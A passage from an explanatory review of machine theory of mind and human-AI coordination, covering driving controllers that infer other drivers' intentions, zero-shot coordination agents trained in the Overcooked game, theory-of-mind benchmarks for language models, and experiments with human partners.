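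Merging looked much less smooth in *Towards Human-Centric Evaluation of Interaction-Aware Automated Vehicle Controllers* (Scarì, Siebinga and Zgonnikov, 2025), which tested an adapted version of this controller with 20 people in a virtual-reality simulator. The participants thought they were always driving against each other. There were 11 collisions in 400 trials with the controller and 3 in 400 between two people, but the difference was not statistically significant. People did spend significantly more time watching the automated car than a human-driven one, and they felt safe less often at the end of a merge with it. One wrote that it "didn't know what he wanted to do". A controller that assumes drivers know the car's plan will mispredict them if they cannot work that plan out.

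Scarì and colleagues had changed the controller's model of the car's motion and retuned its rewards, so the tuning may explain some of this. Most participants were also students or researchers at one technical university. Still, better tuning may not solve the problem that people react differently. Of the 13 who noticed a difference between the cars, five said they responded by taking the initiative, for example by speeding up to get ahead, and seven by becoming more cautious. A single reward function for all drivers would be wrong about one group or the other.

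One solution is to estimate how each driver differs. Psychologists measure social value orientation, the weight that someone gives to another person's interests, and often express it as an angle φ:

value = cos(φ) × own gain + sin(φ) × other's gain

A driver's social value orientation is an angle that describes how they weigh their own gains against other people's. Suppose that when a driver lets another car in, the driver loses 1 unit and the other driver gains 3. A completely selfish driver, at 0°, will not yield, but one who weighs both equally, at 45°, will. The two options are equally good at about 18°, so a driver who yields probably has a larger angle, and an autonomous car can use this to predict the driver's next move. Schwarting and colleagues used such estimates in 2019 to predict merges and left turns across oncoming traffic. Their paper, *Social behavior for autonomous vehicles*,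 reports that including social value orientation reduced prediction error by 25%.

MIT AeroAstro's *AI assistant monitors teamwork to promote effective collaboration* (2024) describes software with more deeply nested reasoning. It models what each team member believes about the others' plans and sends a message when those beliefs conflict. If two rescuers each think the other has searched a room, the software can tell them that nobody has. For now, it chooses from a set of possible beliefs given in advance, so it has the same limitation as the patrol car example. Its developers hope to use machine learning to generate new hypotheses while the team is working.

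### Learning to model minds from examples

Engineers have to write down the goals, costs and choice rules that an inverse planner uses. Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues (2018), in *Machine Theory of Mind*, tried to learn these from behaviour instead. Their neural network, ToMnet, was trained on the behaviour of simulated agents that moved around small grids to collect coloured objects. One part of the network summarised an agent's behaviour in earlier episodes to represent its character. A second part summarised its behaviour in the current episode to represent its state of mind. A third used both summaries to predict what the agent would do next.

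The researchers also built a version of the Sally-Anne test. An agent saw its favourite object, had to go somewhere else first, and could then return. While it was away, the objects sometimes swapped places, either within its view or outside it. ToMnet passed the test by predicting behaviour based on a false belief, although nobody had programmed it with the idea of a belief.

A learned model can discover categories that its designers did not list. ToMnet sorted one type of agent into two groups, and the researchers then realised that some of these agents followed walls on their left and others walls on their right. But both groups were in the training data. In a simpler experiment with agents that moved at random, ToMnet predicted new agents best when they came from the same kind of population as those it had trained on. A learned model therefore depends on the range of behaviour in its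 data instead of an engineer's list of explanations, and either can omit a case such as an officer holding back traffic.

*A Formal Definition and Meta-model for a Machine Theory of Mind* (Cuzzolin, 2026) argues that theory of mind could help machines predict people in rare situations, but treats how this would work as an open question if the theories come from observation. One possible answer is that a rare situation often combines goals and beliefs that are each familiar separately, as with the woman carrying a mattress.

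*Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (Doering, Malladi and colleagues, 2026) tested a model on simulated pedestrians, who each walked to one of 24 places, for example to eat or attend a class. Each pedestrian had fixed preferences and believed that some places were closed, although all of them were open. The model estimated these preferences and beliefs from earlier walks, then used the estimates and the current path to predict the destination. During training, it received the pedestrians' true preferences and beliefs from the simulator, but nobody has such labels for real people.

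Given half of the path, the learned model predicted the destination correctly 36.3% of the time, about the same as Bayesian inverse planning at 34.8%. Given the complete path, it was correct only 55.6% of the time, compared with 93.1% for inverse planning. The inverse planner benefited from assuming that pedestrians take nearly the shortest route, which was true in this test but often isn't true of real people. The learned model was also hampered by averaging over all the steps of a walk, which reduced the influence of the last step.

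The learned model did about as well with new pedestrians, at 56.9%, and reached 51.9% with new combinations of false beliefs. So it could handle unfamiliar people whose mental states combined familiar elements. It could not have predicted a walk to a place outside its fixed list of 24.

The model estimated beliefs poorly. It was right 76.1% of the time about whether a pedestrian thought a place was open. Always answering "open" would have been right at least 79% of the time, because no pedestrian thought that more than five of the 24 places were closed. Doering and colleagues had deliberately trained the model to look for the rarer false beliefs, which lowers overall accuracy somewhat. Removing the part that estimates beliefs changed the accuracy of the predicted destinations by less than one percentage point. Keeping that part lets a researcher ask what a pedestrian would do after hearing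 that the café had closed. When Doering and colleagues marked the true destination as closed in the pedestrian's beliefs, the model reliably gave that destination a lower probability.

### Language models as a source of explanations

Language models offer another way to extend the list. They have trained on many descriptions of why people do things, probably including why officers hold back traffic. *AutoToM* (2025) proposes a model of the relevant beliefs and goals for each question, adjusts it as needed, and runs inverse planning on it. In *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human--Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (2026), a robot helps a person build something without knowing the person's target design. A language model predicts what the person would do for each candidate design, then compares the predictions with what the person did. The candidates still come from a given set,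 but nobody has to write the likelihood as a formula.

A system that generates explanations after an event can invent a bad one that fits the event perfectly. For example, "the officer wanted to sweep across the lanes at exactly that moment" makes the sweep certain, so it has a perfect likelihood, but it was very improbable beforehand and predicts nothing else. The system therefore needs sensible prior probabilities for its explanations, and it is not clear that a language model's judgments of plausibility match how often things happen on a road.

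Choosing between known explanations is easier, but the six language models tested in *Self-Driving Negotiator* (Kumar, 2026) were still unreliable at acting on the answer. Every half second, a model received a written description of the traffic and chose what to do. The other road user had one of two hidden intentions, such as to yield or to keep going. The table gives success rates in percent for three of the models and for a policy that always proceeds.

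| Policy | Unmarked junction | Pedestrian who may only pretend to cross | Merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 83 | 71 | 50 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96 | 49 | 56 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 98 | 17 | 52 |
| Always proceed | 49 | 61 | 64 |

A few hand-written rules that responded to the other road user's behaviour succeeded at least 89% of the time in each scenario. DeepSeek was nearly perfect at the junction, but with pedestrians it usually ran out of time because it kept braking. At the junction, another model, Mistral Small, chose the right manoeuvre for the other driver's intention in 92% of cases but got through successfully in only 58%.

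In the hardest version of the junction test, a driver who meant to keep going first braked as if to yield. Qwen's success rate fell from 90% to 40% and DeepSeek's from 90% to 60%, while Gemini's stayed near 100%, apparently because it waited until the other driver had committed to a course. All six models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do considerably better. The test uses no cameras, and it never requires a model to come up with an intention other than yielding or keeping going.

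### When people follow different customs

Even when a machine considers the correct explanation, its posterior can be wrong if its prior or likelihood was estimated in a different environment. Scarì and colleagues note that drivers in Germany customarily let others merge onto highways, while drivers in some other countries may not. In this case, errors in the prior and the likelihood have different consequences.

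Suppose that 70% of drivers in one town let a merging car in, but only 10% do in a nearby city. In both places, a driver who intends to yield is three times as likely to ease off as one who does not. A driver who eases off therefore has an 88% chance of yielding in the town and a 25% chance in the city. A car that kept the town's 70% as its prior would be far too confident that city drivers would yield. Further evidence would correct its estimate, because the same behaviour is equally strong evidence in both places. If the driver then closed the gap, for example, the car would lower its estimate.

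A wrong likelihood is worse, because more evidence can increase the error. Some drivers flash their headlights to say "go ahead" and others to say "I'm not stopping". Suppose that drivers who are yielding flash four times as often as those who are not where the software was trained, but only a quarter as often in the new city. Starting from even odds, the software calculates an 80% probability that the driver is yielding after one flash and 94% after two. The correct probabilities are 20% and 6%.

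Nakahashi and Yamada (2018), in *Modeling Human Inference of Others' Intentions in Complex Situations*, asked people to guess someone's goal from part of their path. When many plans could achieve the same goal, a model with an added bias toward predictable plans matched these guesses better than exact inverse planning did. A car that edges forward as a signal therefore needs a model of how drivers will interpret the movement, which may differ from what an ideal reasoner would conclude.

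Some of these errors are fairly easy to detect. A car can observe whether a driver yields in the few seconds after a flash, so it could record many merges in a new city and re-estimate what a flash means there before relying on it. An inferred belief is harder to check because different beliefs can lead to the same behaviour. A pedestrian who steps out in front of a car may not have seen it, or may have seen it and expected it to stop, and the recording can look the same in both cases.

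## Training a machine to work with new people in new places

Someone has to specify the goals, beliefs and customs that an inverse planner should consider. A network can instead learn to respond to partners without such a list, by attempting a shared task millions of times with simulated ones. Researchers then test it with a new partner, with no practice together beforehand, which is called zero-shot coordination. The result depends on both the partners and the environments used in training.

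### Why practice with a copy fails

An agent's most readily available practice partner is a copy of itself. Training with such copies, called self-play, has produced programs that beat human experts at Go. In *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) explain that self-play works less well for teamwork because both partners lose when a teammate plays worse than the program expects, whereas the program gains when an opponent does.

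*Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (Jha, Carvalho and colleagues, 2025) shows the problem in a simple game. Two players, red and blue, start on opposite sides of a small grid. Two green squares, one at the top and one at the bottom, are equally far from both players. The pair loses 1 point on every step and earns 3 on every step that the players stand on different green squares. Over 100 steps, a perfect pair loses 3 points while walking for three steps, then gains a net 2 points on each of the other 97, for a total of 191.

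Red can go up and blue down, or the other way round. Both solutions earn 191, so self-play settles on whichever it finds first, and after that neither copy gains by trying the other. If red comes from a training run that settled on "red up" and blue from one that settled on "blue up", both go to the top square and the pair scores −100. If the two conventions are equally common and neither agent changes course, half of all new pairs collide in this way, and the average score falls from 191 to 45.5.

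Pairing agents from separate training runs is called cross-play. The difference between an agent's self-play and cross-play scores indicates how much it relies on private conventions. These conventions can be much stranger than "red up". Carroll and colleagues describe agents for Hanabi, a cooperative card game, that used the hint "red" or "yellow" to mean that a partner's newest card was playable. A good cross-play score can mislead, because separate runs may have picked up the same habit, such as always walking clockwise. Tests with people, or with agents trained by other methods, guard against this.

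### Overcooked and its practice partners

Carroll and colleagues built a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, which most later studies use. Two cooks share a small kitchen laid out as a grid. They put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps, put the soup in a dish and serve it for 20 points. In one of the five kitchens, the cooks keep bumping into each other, and in another, a counter separates them so that neither can make soup alone.

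The researchers recorded people playing together and used behaviour cloning to make two simulated humans for each kitchen, one for practice and one for testing. Self-play agents scored far worse with the test human than with copies of themselves. Agents that had trained with the practice human did much better, even though it was a crude imitation that sometimes got stuck. Tests with real people showed a similar but weaker pattern.

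Two years later, Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, replaced the recordings with a population of partners. They trained 32 agents by self-play in separate runs and kept three versions of each: untrained, halfway to its final score, and finished. They then froze these agents and trained a new one to work with all of them, a method they call Fictitious Co-Play. Because the partners come from separate runs, they follow different conventions, and the unfinished versions are also less skilled.

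Practising with clumsy partners as well as fully trained ones more than doubled the number of soups the agent and a simulated human delivered per game, from 4.7 to 10.6. In a study with 114 people, participants scored higher with the Fictitious Co-Play agent than with agents trained by self-play or with a simulated human, and they preferred it.

### One partner in very many kitchens

Strouse and colleagues varied the partner and kept the kitchens the same. Jha and colleagues instead had their agent practise only with a copy of itself, in a different environment each time.

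In the two-destination game, the agent trained with random starting positions for the players and random placements of the green squares, but never on the original arrangement. Paired with agents from other training runs, it scored 93.1% of the maximum on the original arrangement, where perfect play scores 95.5%. Fictitious Co-Play could handle new partners on the arrangement it had trained on but failed when the squares moved. Ordinary self-play failed in both cases.

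Moving the squares probably helps with new partners partly because, in most random arrangements, one way of sharing out the squares is shorter, so agents from separate runs will agree on it. In the original arrangement neither way is shorter, which suggests that the agent also responds to its partner's moves. A version without memory of earlier steps never achieved a positive score. Even in this game, when Jha and colleagues added a second pair of squares, making four solutions, their agent scored only 40% of the maximum with new partners, compared with 25% for the population method and 8% for self-play.

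For Overcooked, the researchers wrote a program that can generate about 10¹⁷ different solvable kitchens. Every method received three billion steps of training. Fictitious Co-Play and E3T both scored zero in 100 new kitchens. E3T, the strongest earlier method, adds random actions to the practice partner and trains a network to predict what the partner will do. These agents had learned routines such as walking to the third square from the left, which are useless once the pots move. The agent trained in many kitchens did well in the new ones. It also had the best cross-play scores of these methods in the five original kitchens, even though only the other methods had trained there.

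More training in one kitchen raised the machine's score there but lowered it in new kitchens. Similarly, further training on one task made the robot policy π0.5 worse at reaching objects in new positions.

Eighty people then played with the agents in the two hardest original kitchens. They scored higher with Jha and colleagues' agent than with Fictitious Co-Play, but lower than with E3T, which had practised in those kitchens. They gave Jha and colleagues' agent better ratings, finding it more adaptable and less frustrating. It collided with people less often and moved out of their way, even when this meant making fewer soups. It also adapted to people whose strategy was poor, which may have lowered the score further. Someone sharing a real kitchen with a robot might well accept a lower output if the robot bumped into them less often.

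### Varying partners and kitchens together

Jha and colleagues tried varying both the partner's behaviour and the kitchen by adding E3T's random partner actions to their own method, but the average score in the original kitchens fell from 131 to 28. They suspect that the combination needs a larger network and longer training.

*Automatic Curriculum Design for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* (You, Ha and colleagues, 2025) reports more success with 6,000 kitchens. The agent practised with frozen earlier versions of itself, and the training program kept returning to the combinations of partner and kitchen with the lowest scores. In new kitchens with a simulated human, it outperformed agents trained by three other methods, and it also did well with real people. One of those methods, self-play in randomly chosen kitchens, resembles Jha and colleagues' method on a much smaller scale.

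*Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) combines Jha and colleagues' kitchens with Strouse and colleagues' population of partners. We can compare the methods using S(c, p, m), the expected score when agent c works with partner p in kitchen m.

| Method | What training maximises |
|---|---|
| Self-play | S(c, c, m) in one kitchen |
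| Fictitious Co-Play | average of S(c, p, m) over partners, in one kitchen |
| Jha and colleagues | average of S(c, c, m) over kitchens |
| Zhang and colleagues | average of S(c, p, m) over partners and kitchens |

Several agents first learn by self-play across randomly generated kitchens, and the researchers save early, middle and late versions of each. They then freeze these versions and use them as partners for a new agent, which trains with a random partner in a random kitchen.

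The new agent also learns to predict what happens next. Its network summarises the game so far in a list of numbers, z, and uses z and its own action to predict the next state. Training maximises

average score − λ × L, where L = −log P(next state | z, own action)

and λ sets how much prediction counts. The next state depends partly on the partner's move, so a network can predict it well only if z contains information about the partner. Without this prediction, cross-play scores were clearly lower.

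Zhang and colleagues first tested the method in a foraging game where both players must reach the same one of two goals and stay there. Self-play and Fictitious Co-Play failed when the goals moved. Jha and colleagues' method handled new goal positions but did worse with new partners. When both the positions and the partner were new, it scored about half as much as Zhang and colleagues' agent. In this game, self-play still formed private conventions even with varied environments.

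In a test of six agents, 73 people each played one game of Overcooked with each agent. Zhang and colleagues' agent had the highest average score in both kitchens tested, even though four of the other five agents had trained in those kitchens and it had not. People also rated it more adaptable and less frustrating than the others. The test did not include E3T, which had outscored Jha and colleagues' agent when playing with people, so it is unclear whether Zhang and colleagues' method beats the best agent trained for a specific kitchen.

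The network also learned to represent how skilled its partner was. A simple classifier could identify from z whether the partner was an early, middle or late version, and its accuracy improved during the game. The classifier could not do this for Jha and colleagues' agent, which is unsurprising because that agent had never trained with unfinished partners. With human players, the classifier's estimates loosely matched their reported experience with Overcooked.

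The agent's behaviour also varied with its partner's skill. In one situation, the agent held an onion and could add it to a pot that needed one more or a nearer pot that needed two. With a well-trained partner, it usually chose the nearer pot, presumably because the partner would bring the last onion. With a beginner, it more often finished the fuller pot itself. This adaptation is useful but falls well short of a theory of mind. Zhang and colleagues say that z captures general skill rather than what a particular partner intends. Showing that the skill information in z causes the change in behaviour would require altering z directly, as researchers did with driving models' written reasons.

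### Unfamiliar states, not unfamiliar minds

Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025), in *OvercookedV2*, found that much of agents' failure with new partners in Overcooked happens because the partners bring about states that never occurred in training, even though the agents may appear to misunderstand their partners. When the researchers played with Carroll and colleagues' agents and left plates on several counters, the agents sometimes stood in a corner or kept picking up and putting down the same onion.

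They illustrate this with a guessing game. Alice sees a cat or a dog and presses one of several buttons. Each button can light an odd-numbered or an even-numbered bulb, and the game always lights an odd one for one animal and an even one for the other. Bob can always guess the animal by checking whether the number is odd or even, so he doesn't need to know anything about Alice. Yet Bobs trained by self-play failed with new Alices because they had memorised the bulbs that their own Alice used. A Bob who had practised with an Alice pressing buttons at random was right every time.

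To measure the effect in Overcooked, Gessler and colleagues let ten agents play each other, saved every tenth state, and started later training games from those states. The agents still trained only with copies of themselves. The table shows average scores.

| Kitchen | Ordinary self-play, own copy | Ordinary self-play, new partner | Varied starts, own copy | Varied starts, new partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
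| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 259 | 255 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 277 | 276 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 269 | 198 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 200 | 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 184 | 140 |

In two kitchens, the gap between self-play and cross-play was small to begin with. In the others, varied starting states raised scores with new partners by 40% to 137%. Gessler and colleagues conclude that poor coverage of states explains most of the gap. The results support this for Forced Coordination, where the gap shrank from 61 points to 8, but less so for Coordination Ring, where it shrank only from 118 to 71. Some of the remaining failures may instead come from partners following conflicting conventions, such as which way to walk round the ring.

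This matters for theory of mind because an agent that freezes when it sees a plate on the wrong counter would gain nothing from knowing what its partner believes. A high score with strangers in the original Overcooked is therefore weak evidence that an agent understands them. A method that infers the partner's intentions, such as the one in *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026), should be compared with an agent trained on equally varied states. The finding also helps explain why practising in many kitchens with a single partner worked so well, since it exposed the agent to far more states.

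Dividing the agent's work between two networks can also help. In *Implicitly Aligning Humans and Autonomous Agents through Shared Task Abstractions*, Aroca-Ouellette, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues (2025) used one network to pick a subtask from a list, such as "place onion in pot", and another to work out the steps. The subtasks stay the same when the pots move, and in modified kitchens the agent scored more than ten times as much as agents without this division. It also did at least 18% better with human partners. The researchers had to write the list of subtasks themselves.

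### When the partner knows something the machine does not

In the original game, both cooks see the whole kitchen, so neither has information the other lacks. Gessler and colleagues' version, OvercookedV2, limits each cook's view and adds recipes that may be visible to only one of them. In some kitchens, the informed cook can give up points to press a button that displays the recipe to both. In others, the cooks have to infer the recipe from the ingredient their partner puts in the pot.

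The hardest kitchens have no button, and the cooks learn only whether a delivery was correct. They have to invent a code during the game. For example, the cook who knows the recipe might leave an onion on the counter, and the other might guess which recipe it means. If the delivery is correct, both can use an onion to mean that recipe from then on. They can't rely on a convention fixed in training, because a new partner may not share it.

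In 2025, Gessler and colleagues tested four methods here, found that all did badly, and concluded that the game needed fundamentally new algorithms. General-purpose AI models have since made that conclusion out of date. *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues, 2026) gave models the rules of the game and up to two hours to write and test a program that would cooperate with unknown partners. The models could test a program only with copies of itself or with partners they had written. The finished program then played without further help from the model. The table gives average scores when programs from separate runs played together.

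| Kitchen | Best of the four 2025 methods | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipe button, simple | 46 | 137 | 134 |
| Recipe button, ring | 6 | 150 | 130 |
| Code invented during play, simple | 6 | 155 | 172 |
| Code invented during play, wide | 23 | 177 | 218 |
| Recipe shown by cooking, simple | 112 | 191 | 196 |
| Recipe shown by cooking, wide | 62 | 211 | 203 |

Programs by different models also worked together, including in two newly designed kitchens, which suggests some skill at coordination rather than just the similarity between two copies of one model. GPT-6 Astra could not name any of the six kitchens in the table, so it had probably not memorised solutions to them. Some programs modelled how the partner would respond, detected when the partner broke a convention, and proposed a new one. In this sense the models wrote a small theory of mind into the code,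 though weaker models did worse.

Conventions can also be written down in advance, so a newcomer who can read them doesn't have to infer them all. In Hanabi, Chirra and colleagues used a partner program that follows a published set of human conventions. An established zero-shot method scored about 5 out of 25 with this partner. Claude Fable 5.1's programs scored 14.9, and 20.3 once the model had read the conventions. Chirra and colleagues warn against treating these games between programs as evidence of safe or effective coordination with people in the real world.

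In *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Benintendi, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2026) instead train agents to look at the same conspicuous objects as their partners. A new partner can see those objects too, so they are a better basis for coordination than a private code. The method improved cooperation with unknown partners.

### Partners who adapt in turn

The practice partners in Strouse and colleagues' population never learn anything new about the agent, whereas people do. Two partners who both adjust can repeatedly fail to coordinate, like pedestrians who keep stepping aside to the same side.

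In *NestRL*, Biswas, Kalwar and colleagues (2026) studied this in a version of Overcooked where two cooks must settle on one of three salads without talking. Two adaptive agents trained together again developed private conventions. The agents succeeded 100% of the time with their training partners but 18.75% of the time with others. Unfamiliar partners often failed even when both had learned to make the same salad.

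Nested training avoids this by training one level at a time. Level-0 agents follow simple hand-written policies, and level-1 agents learn to adapt to them. The researchers then freeze the level-1 agents and train a level-2 agent to work with several of them. Because the lower level is always frozen, two agents can't develop a private code together. Biswas and colleagues prove that no such code emerges if the level-0 agents use none and a single policy can work perfectly with every partner at the level below.

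Level-1 agents learned to wait and see which salad their partner chose. The level-2 agent had practised with partners who wait, so it usually chose first. It succeeded in 82% of games with new level-1 partners, compared with 63% for the same kind of network trained only with fixed partners. This comparison favours the nested method because the new partners came from the same training procedure as the practice partners. But 25 people also did better with the nested method, completing 79.6% of games compared with 52.0% with the strongest competing method, and their results improved over successive games.

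Recovering from a wrong start was harder. In another version, each partner could make only some of the salads, and the agent picked up an ingredient to see how the partner would react. When the partner could not use that ingredient, the agent switched in 61% of games, and only 21% of those games succeeded.

### What a partner is able to do

A person who leaves a bulky box for the robot may prefer lighter work or be unable to lift it. The difference matters for the next job, because a bad back will limit what the person can lift in the garage as well as in the kitchen. Tisnikar, Swieczkowska and colleagues (2026), in *Partner Capability Estimation for Task-Agnostic Adaptation in Ad-Hoc Teamwork*, adapt inverse planning to infer abilities instead of goals.

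Their method describes a partner by a list of abilities, each present or absent. After a task, it generates many possible lists at random, plans how the team would have worked under each, and keeps the lists whose plan resembles what happened. The estimated probability that the partner has ability i is then

number of kept lists that include i / number of kept lists

In a simulated flat with 20 abilities, the simulated person could overrule the robot when its choice did not fit the person's plan. At first the person overruled about 75% of the robot's actions. After several tasks, the share fell below 30% for a person who could do almost everything and below 5% for one who could do little. In Overcooked, where many different plans score about equally well, the method was still wrong about nearly a fifth of the abilities after five tasks.

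This problem was worse with real people. In 225 recorded games, the 15 participants often departed from the single best plan, so the method rejected correct lists. A revised version simulates several plans for each list and keeps the list if any of them fits, which improved the estimates substantially. The study only analysed recordings, so no robot used the estimates to help anyone. The method also assumes that the robot knows the goal and that the partner knows what both of them can do.

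### From grid worlds to physical work

The new kitchens in these studies are rearrangements of the old ones. They have the same onions, pots and rules, and six actions are enough for every task. A robot in a real kitchen may find a pan with a loose handle or a person reaching across the hob, and changing the layout doesn't reproduce either situation. Chirra and colleagues' models also received the complete rules of each game in writing, which nobody can supply for a household.

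Practice is also much faster in a simulated grid. Jha and colleagues' simulator runs ten million steps a minute, so three billion steps take five hours. At five steps a second, the speed at which people played in Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues' study, the same practice would take 19 years without a break, with a partner present throughout. To fill the role of the partly trained partners that proved so valuable, people would have to get in the robot's way. Simulation can replace some of this real-world practice, but *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026), which describes another method for Overcooked, notes that real use would require checking safety and how well the training carries over from simulation.

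Robots from Physical Intelligence and Figure did chores in homes where they had never trained, but those tests measured what a robot could do by itself. The Overcooked agents worked with strangers, but only through a web browser and for about a minute at a time. Neither set of tests had a robot share the work with a stranger in an unfamiliar home.

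## Whether modelling the other mind improves teamwork

Most of the Overcooked agents learned to work with strangers through practice alone, and at least one came to represent its partner's skill without being programmed to. Deliberately building theory of mind into a machine might improve teamwork further. But a machine can answer questions about people's beliefs correctly without using the answers when it acts, and even if it acts sensibly on what it infers, its team may do no better. Different experiments test whether machines answer such questions correctly, whether they act on what they infer, and whether their teams improve.

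### Answering questions about beliefs

Researchers usually test language models with short stories like the one about Sally and Anne. A first-order question asks what someone believes, and a second-order question asks what one person thinks another believes.

Zhong, Lai and colleagues (2026) found in *From Shortcuts to Reasoning* that a model can answer many of these questions without considering anyone's beliefs. They asked a language model to propose simple rules for guessing the answers in eight popular datasets, and tested the rules on further questions. They also checked whether the wording gave answers away. Four of the datasets had serious shortcuts, and the worst was Hi-ToM, whose questions nest beliefs up to four levels deep. One rule got 95% of them right just by looking up where an object was when a particular character left the scene.

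Models trained on such data learn the shortcut. After such training, the accuracy of a model with 7 billion parameters rose from 62% to about 95% on one flawed dataset but fell from 44% to about 35% on Hi-ToM.

Zhong and colleagues then used the four datasets without known shortcuts to compare two ways of training. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learned to output the correct answer directly. In reinforcement learning, it wrote out its reasoning first and was rewarded if its final answer was correct. The table shows accuracy in percent. OpenToM consists of written stories, and MMToM combines text with images.

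| Test | Before training | Supervised | Reinforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenToM, all questions | 46.4 | 83.1 | 89.1 |
| OpenToM, second-order questions after training only on first-order ones | 45.7 | 65.3 | 74.3 |
| MMToM, familiar setting | 45.0 | 74.3 | 83.3 |
| MMToM, five unfamiliar settings | 47.8 | 67.0 | 80.9 |
| OpenToM, stories rewritten to reverse the answer | 46.0 | 66.0 | 81.2 |

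The supervised model lost 7.3 percentage points and the other model 2.4 when the setting changed from an apartment to places such as a medieval castle. The rewritten stories test causal confusion well because they change a cause of the answer, for example by replacing "like" with "dislike", and leave the rest of the story almost unchanged. The supervised model lost 17 points on them and the other model lost 8.

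The advantage depends on the written reasoning. Reinforcement learning without it scored 78.7% on OpenToM, below supervised training. The supervised model wrote no reasoning, so the comparison doesn't show how well supervised training would do with it.

Transfer to ToMATO, a dataset of conversations, was weaker. Reinforcement learning on OpenToM raised the model's ToMATO score from 67.5% to 70.4%. Training on ToMATO itself raised the score to 90.0%, so little of the possible improvement carried over. The model is small and dates from 2024, so these results are more informative about training methods than about the best current models.

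A high score on such questions may also be a poor guide to behaviour. *Theory of Mind Benchmarks are Broken for Large Language Models* (2024) distinguishes literal theory of mind (predicting what others will do) from functional theory of mind (adapting to them). In rock-paper-scissors against someone who always plays rock, a model with only the literal kind would predict rock but fail to play paper. In experiments with simple games and very simple partners, language models sometimes did well on one kind and badly on the other. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls this the knowing-doing gap.

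### Acting on an unclear instruction

*Theory of Mind in Action* (Saad, Murukannaiah and Singh, 2025) tested whether language models could act on what they inferred. The task takes place on a grid with locked doors, coloured keys and gems. A simulated person walks towards a gem and gives an instruction, and the model has to fetch the right keys. In one scenario, the person stands by a red door and asks for "a red key for this door". A second red door also blocks the way to the gem, so a helpful assistant would bring two keys.

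The researchers wrote 20 scenarios, 12 of them with incomplete or ambiguous instructions. Each model attempted the scenarios with two prompts. One contained two solved problems, and the other seven worked examples with reasoning, plus extra advice, such as inferring which gem the person wanted. Fifty-two people also did ten scenarios each, with much the same information as the shorter prompt. The table gives scores in percent.

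| Who acted | Inferred the goal | Chose the best actions | Gave a correct full plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, two solved problems | 50.0 | 55.0 | 25.0 |
| GPT-4o, seven worked examples | 85.0 | 92.5 | 75.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1, two solved problems | 60.0 | 73.5 | 55.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1, seven worked examples | 80.0 | 73.5 | 70.0 |
| Gemma-3-27B, two solved problems | 5.0 | 30.4 | 5.0 |
| Gemma-3-27B, seven worked examples | 30.0 | 51.3 | 30.0 |
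| People | 80.4 | 86.2 | 71.2 |

With the longer prompt, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 did about as well as people, though the models had more help. With the shorter prompt, GPT-4o did significantly worse than people at inferring the goal. Each model was scored on only 20 scenarios, so a single scenario changes its score by five percentage points.

GPT-4o's actions improved along with its inferences, as one would expect if it acted on them. DeepSeek-R1 inferred the goal more often with the longer prompt, but its actions were no better. With either prompt, it brought only one key to the two red doors and wrongly described the other key as inaccessible, a mistake about the map that limited how much knowing the goal could help.

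The study shows that some models can turn an inferred goal into suitable actions. It does not measure how well a team performs, because the simulated person never reacted to a mistake or clarified an instruction.

### Results with human partners

*Mutual Theory of Mind in Human-AI Collaboration* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports an early test with human partners. A person and an agent made burgers in a ring-shaped kitchen in a version of the game Overcooked. The agent combined hand-written rules with the language model GPT-4o mini. Its theory-of-mind module periodically generated a short description of the person's habits and plans, with advice on how to adapt, which the agent used to choose tasks and write messages. The researchers could switch off the module without changing the rest of the agent.

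Sixty-eight people played three games with the agent's module on and three with it off, without knowing which was which. Counting each person's best game, the teams averaged about 171 points in both conditions. People agreed more strongly that the agent understood them when the module was on, but the difference was modest, at about a third of a standard deviation. They mostly judged this from the agent's actions, such as whether it avoided repeating a job they were already doing.

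The module had looked more useful in simulation. In games with a fixed computer partner, the average score was 115.5 without the module and 136 with it. The researchers considered this conclusive, but each average came from only ten games and the difference is about 1.6 times its standard error, so chance could explain it.

Messages didn't help either. Teams in which the person and the agent could message each other scored lowest. Most people who could write to the agent sent less than one message per game, and they found that writing distracted them from cooking.

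In *Facilitating Human-AI Coordination through Computational Theory of Mind*, Seow, Heidari and Gonzalez (2025) tested a simpler kind of mind modelling. A person and an agent played a medic and a firefighter, who each chose one of two rooms to search in a burning building. In some rounds they would save the most people by choosing the same room, and in others by splitting up. A basic agent learned from experience which rooms gave good results and ignored its partner. A predicting agent assumed its partner learned like the basic agent, predicted the partner's choice, and picked the best room given that choice.

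In simulations, a predicting agent paired with a basic one did best, especially when the two agents had to split up. This advantage disappeared in tests with 194 people. On a scale from 0 (the worst possible result) to 1 (the best), teams averaged 0.64 with the predicting agent and 0.65 with the basic one. The average was 0.54 with a partner that chose at random and 0.86 with an optimal partner, so better coordination could have raised the score considerably.

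The likely reason is that the agent mispredicted people about a third of the time. Suppose a team scores 1 for splitting up and 0 for choosing the same room. An agent that always takes the room it expects its partner to avoid will score 1 whenever its prediction is right, which here is 65% of the time, only 15 percentage points better than a coin toss. When the researchers fitted the model to each person's recorded choices, its accuracy reached 80%, and teams did better in replays of the rounds that required splitting up. People in a replay cannot respond to the agent's new choices, but they couldn't respond in the original experiment either, because the researchers had hidden the agent's choices from them.

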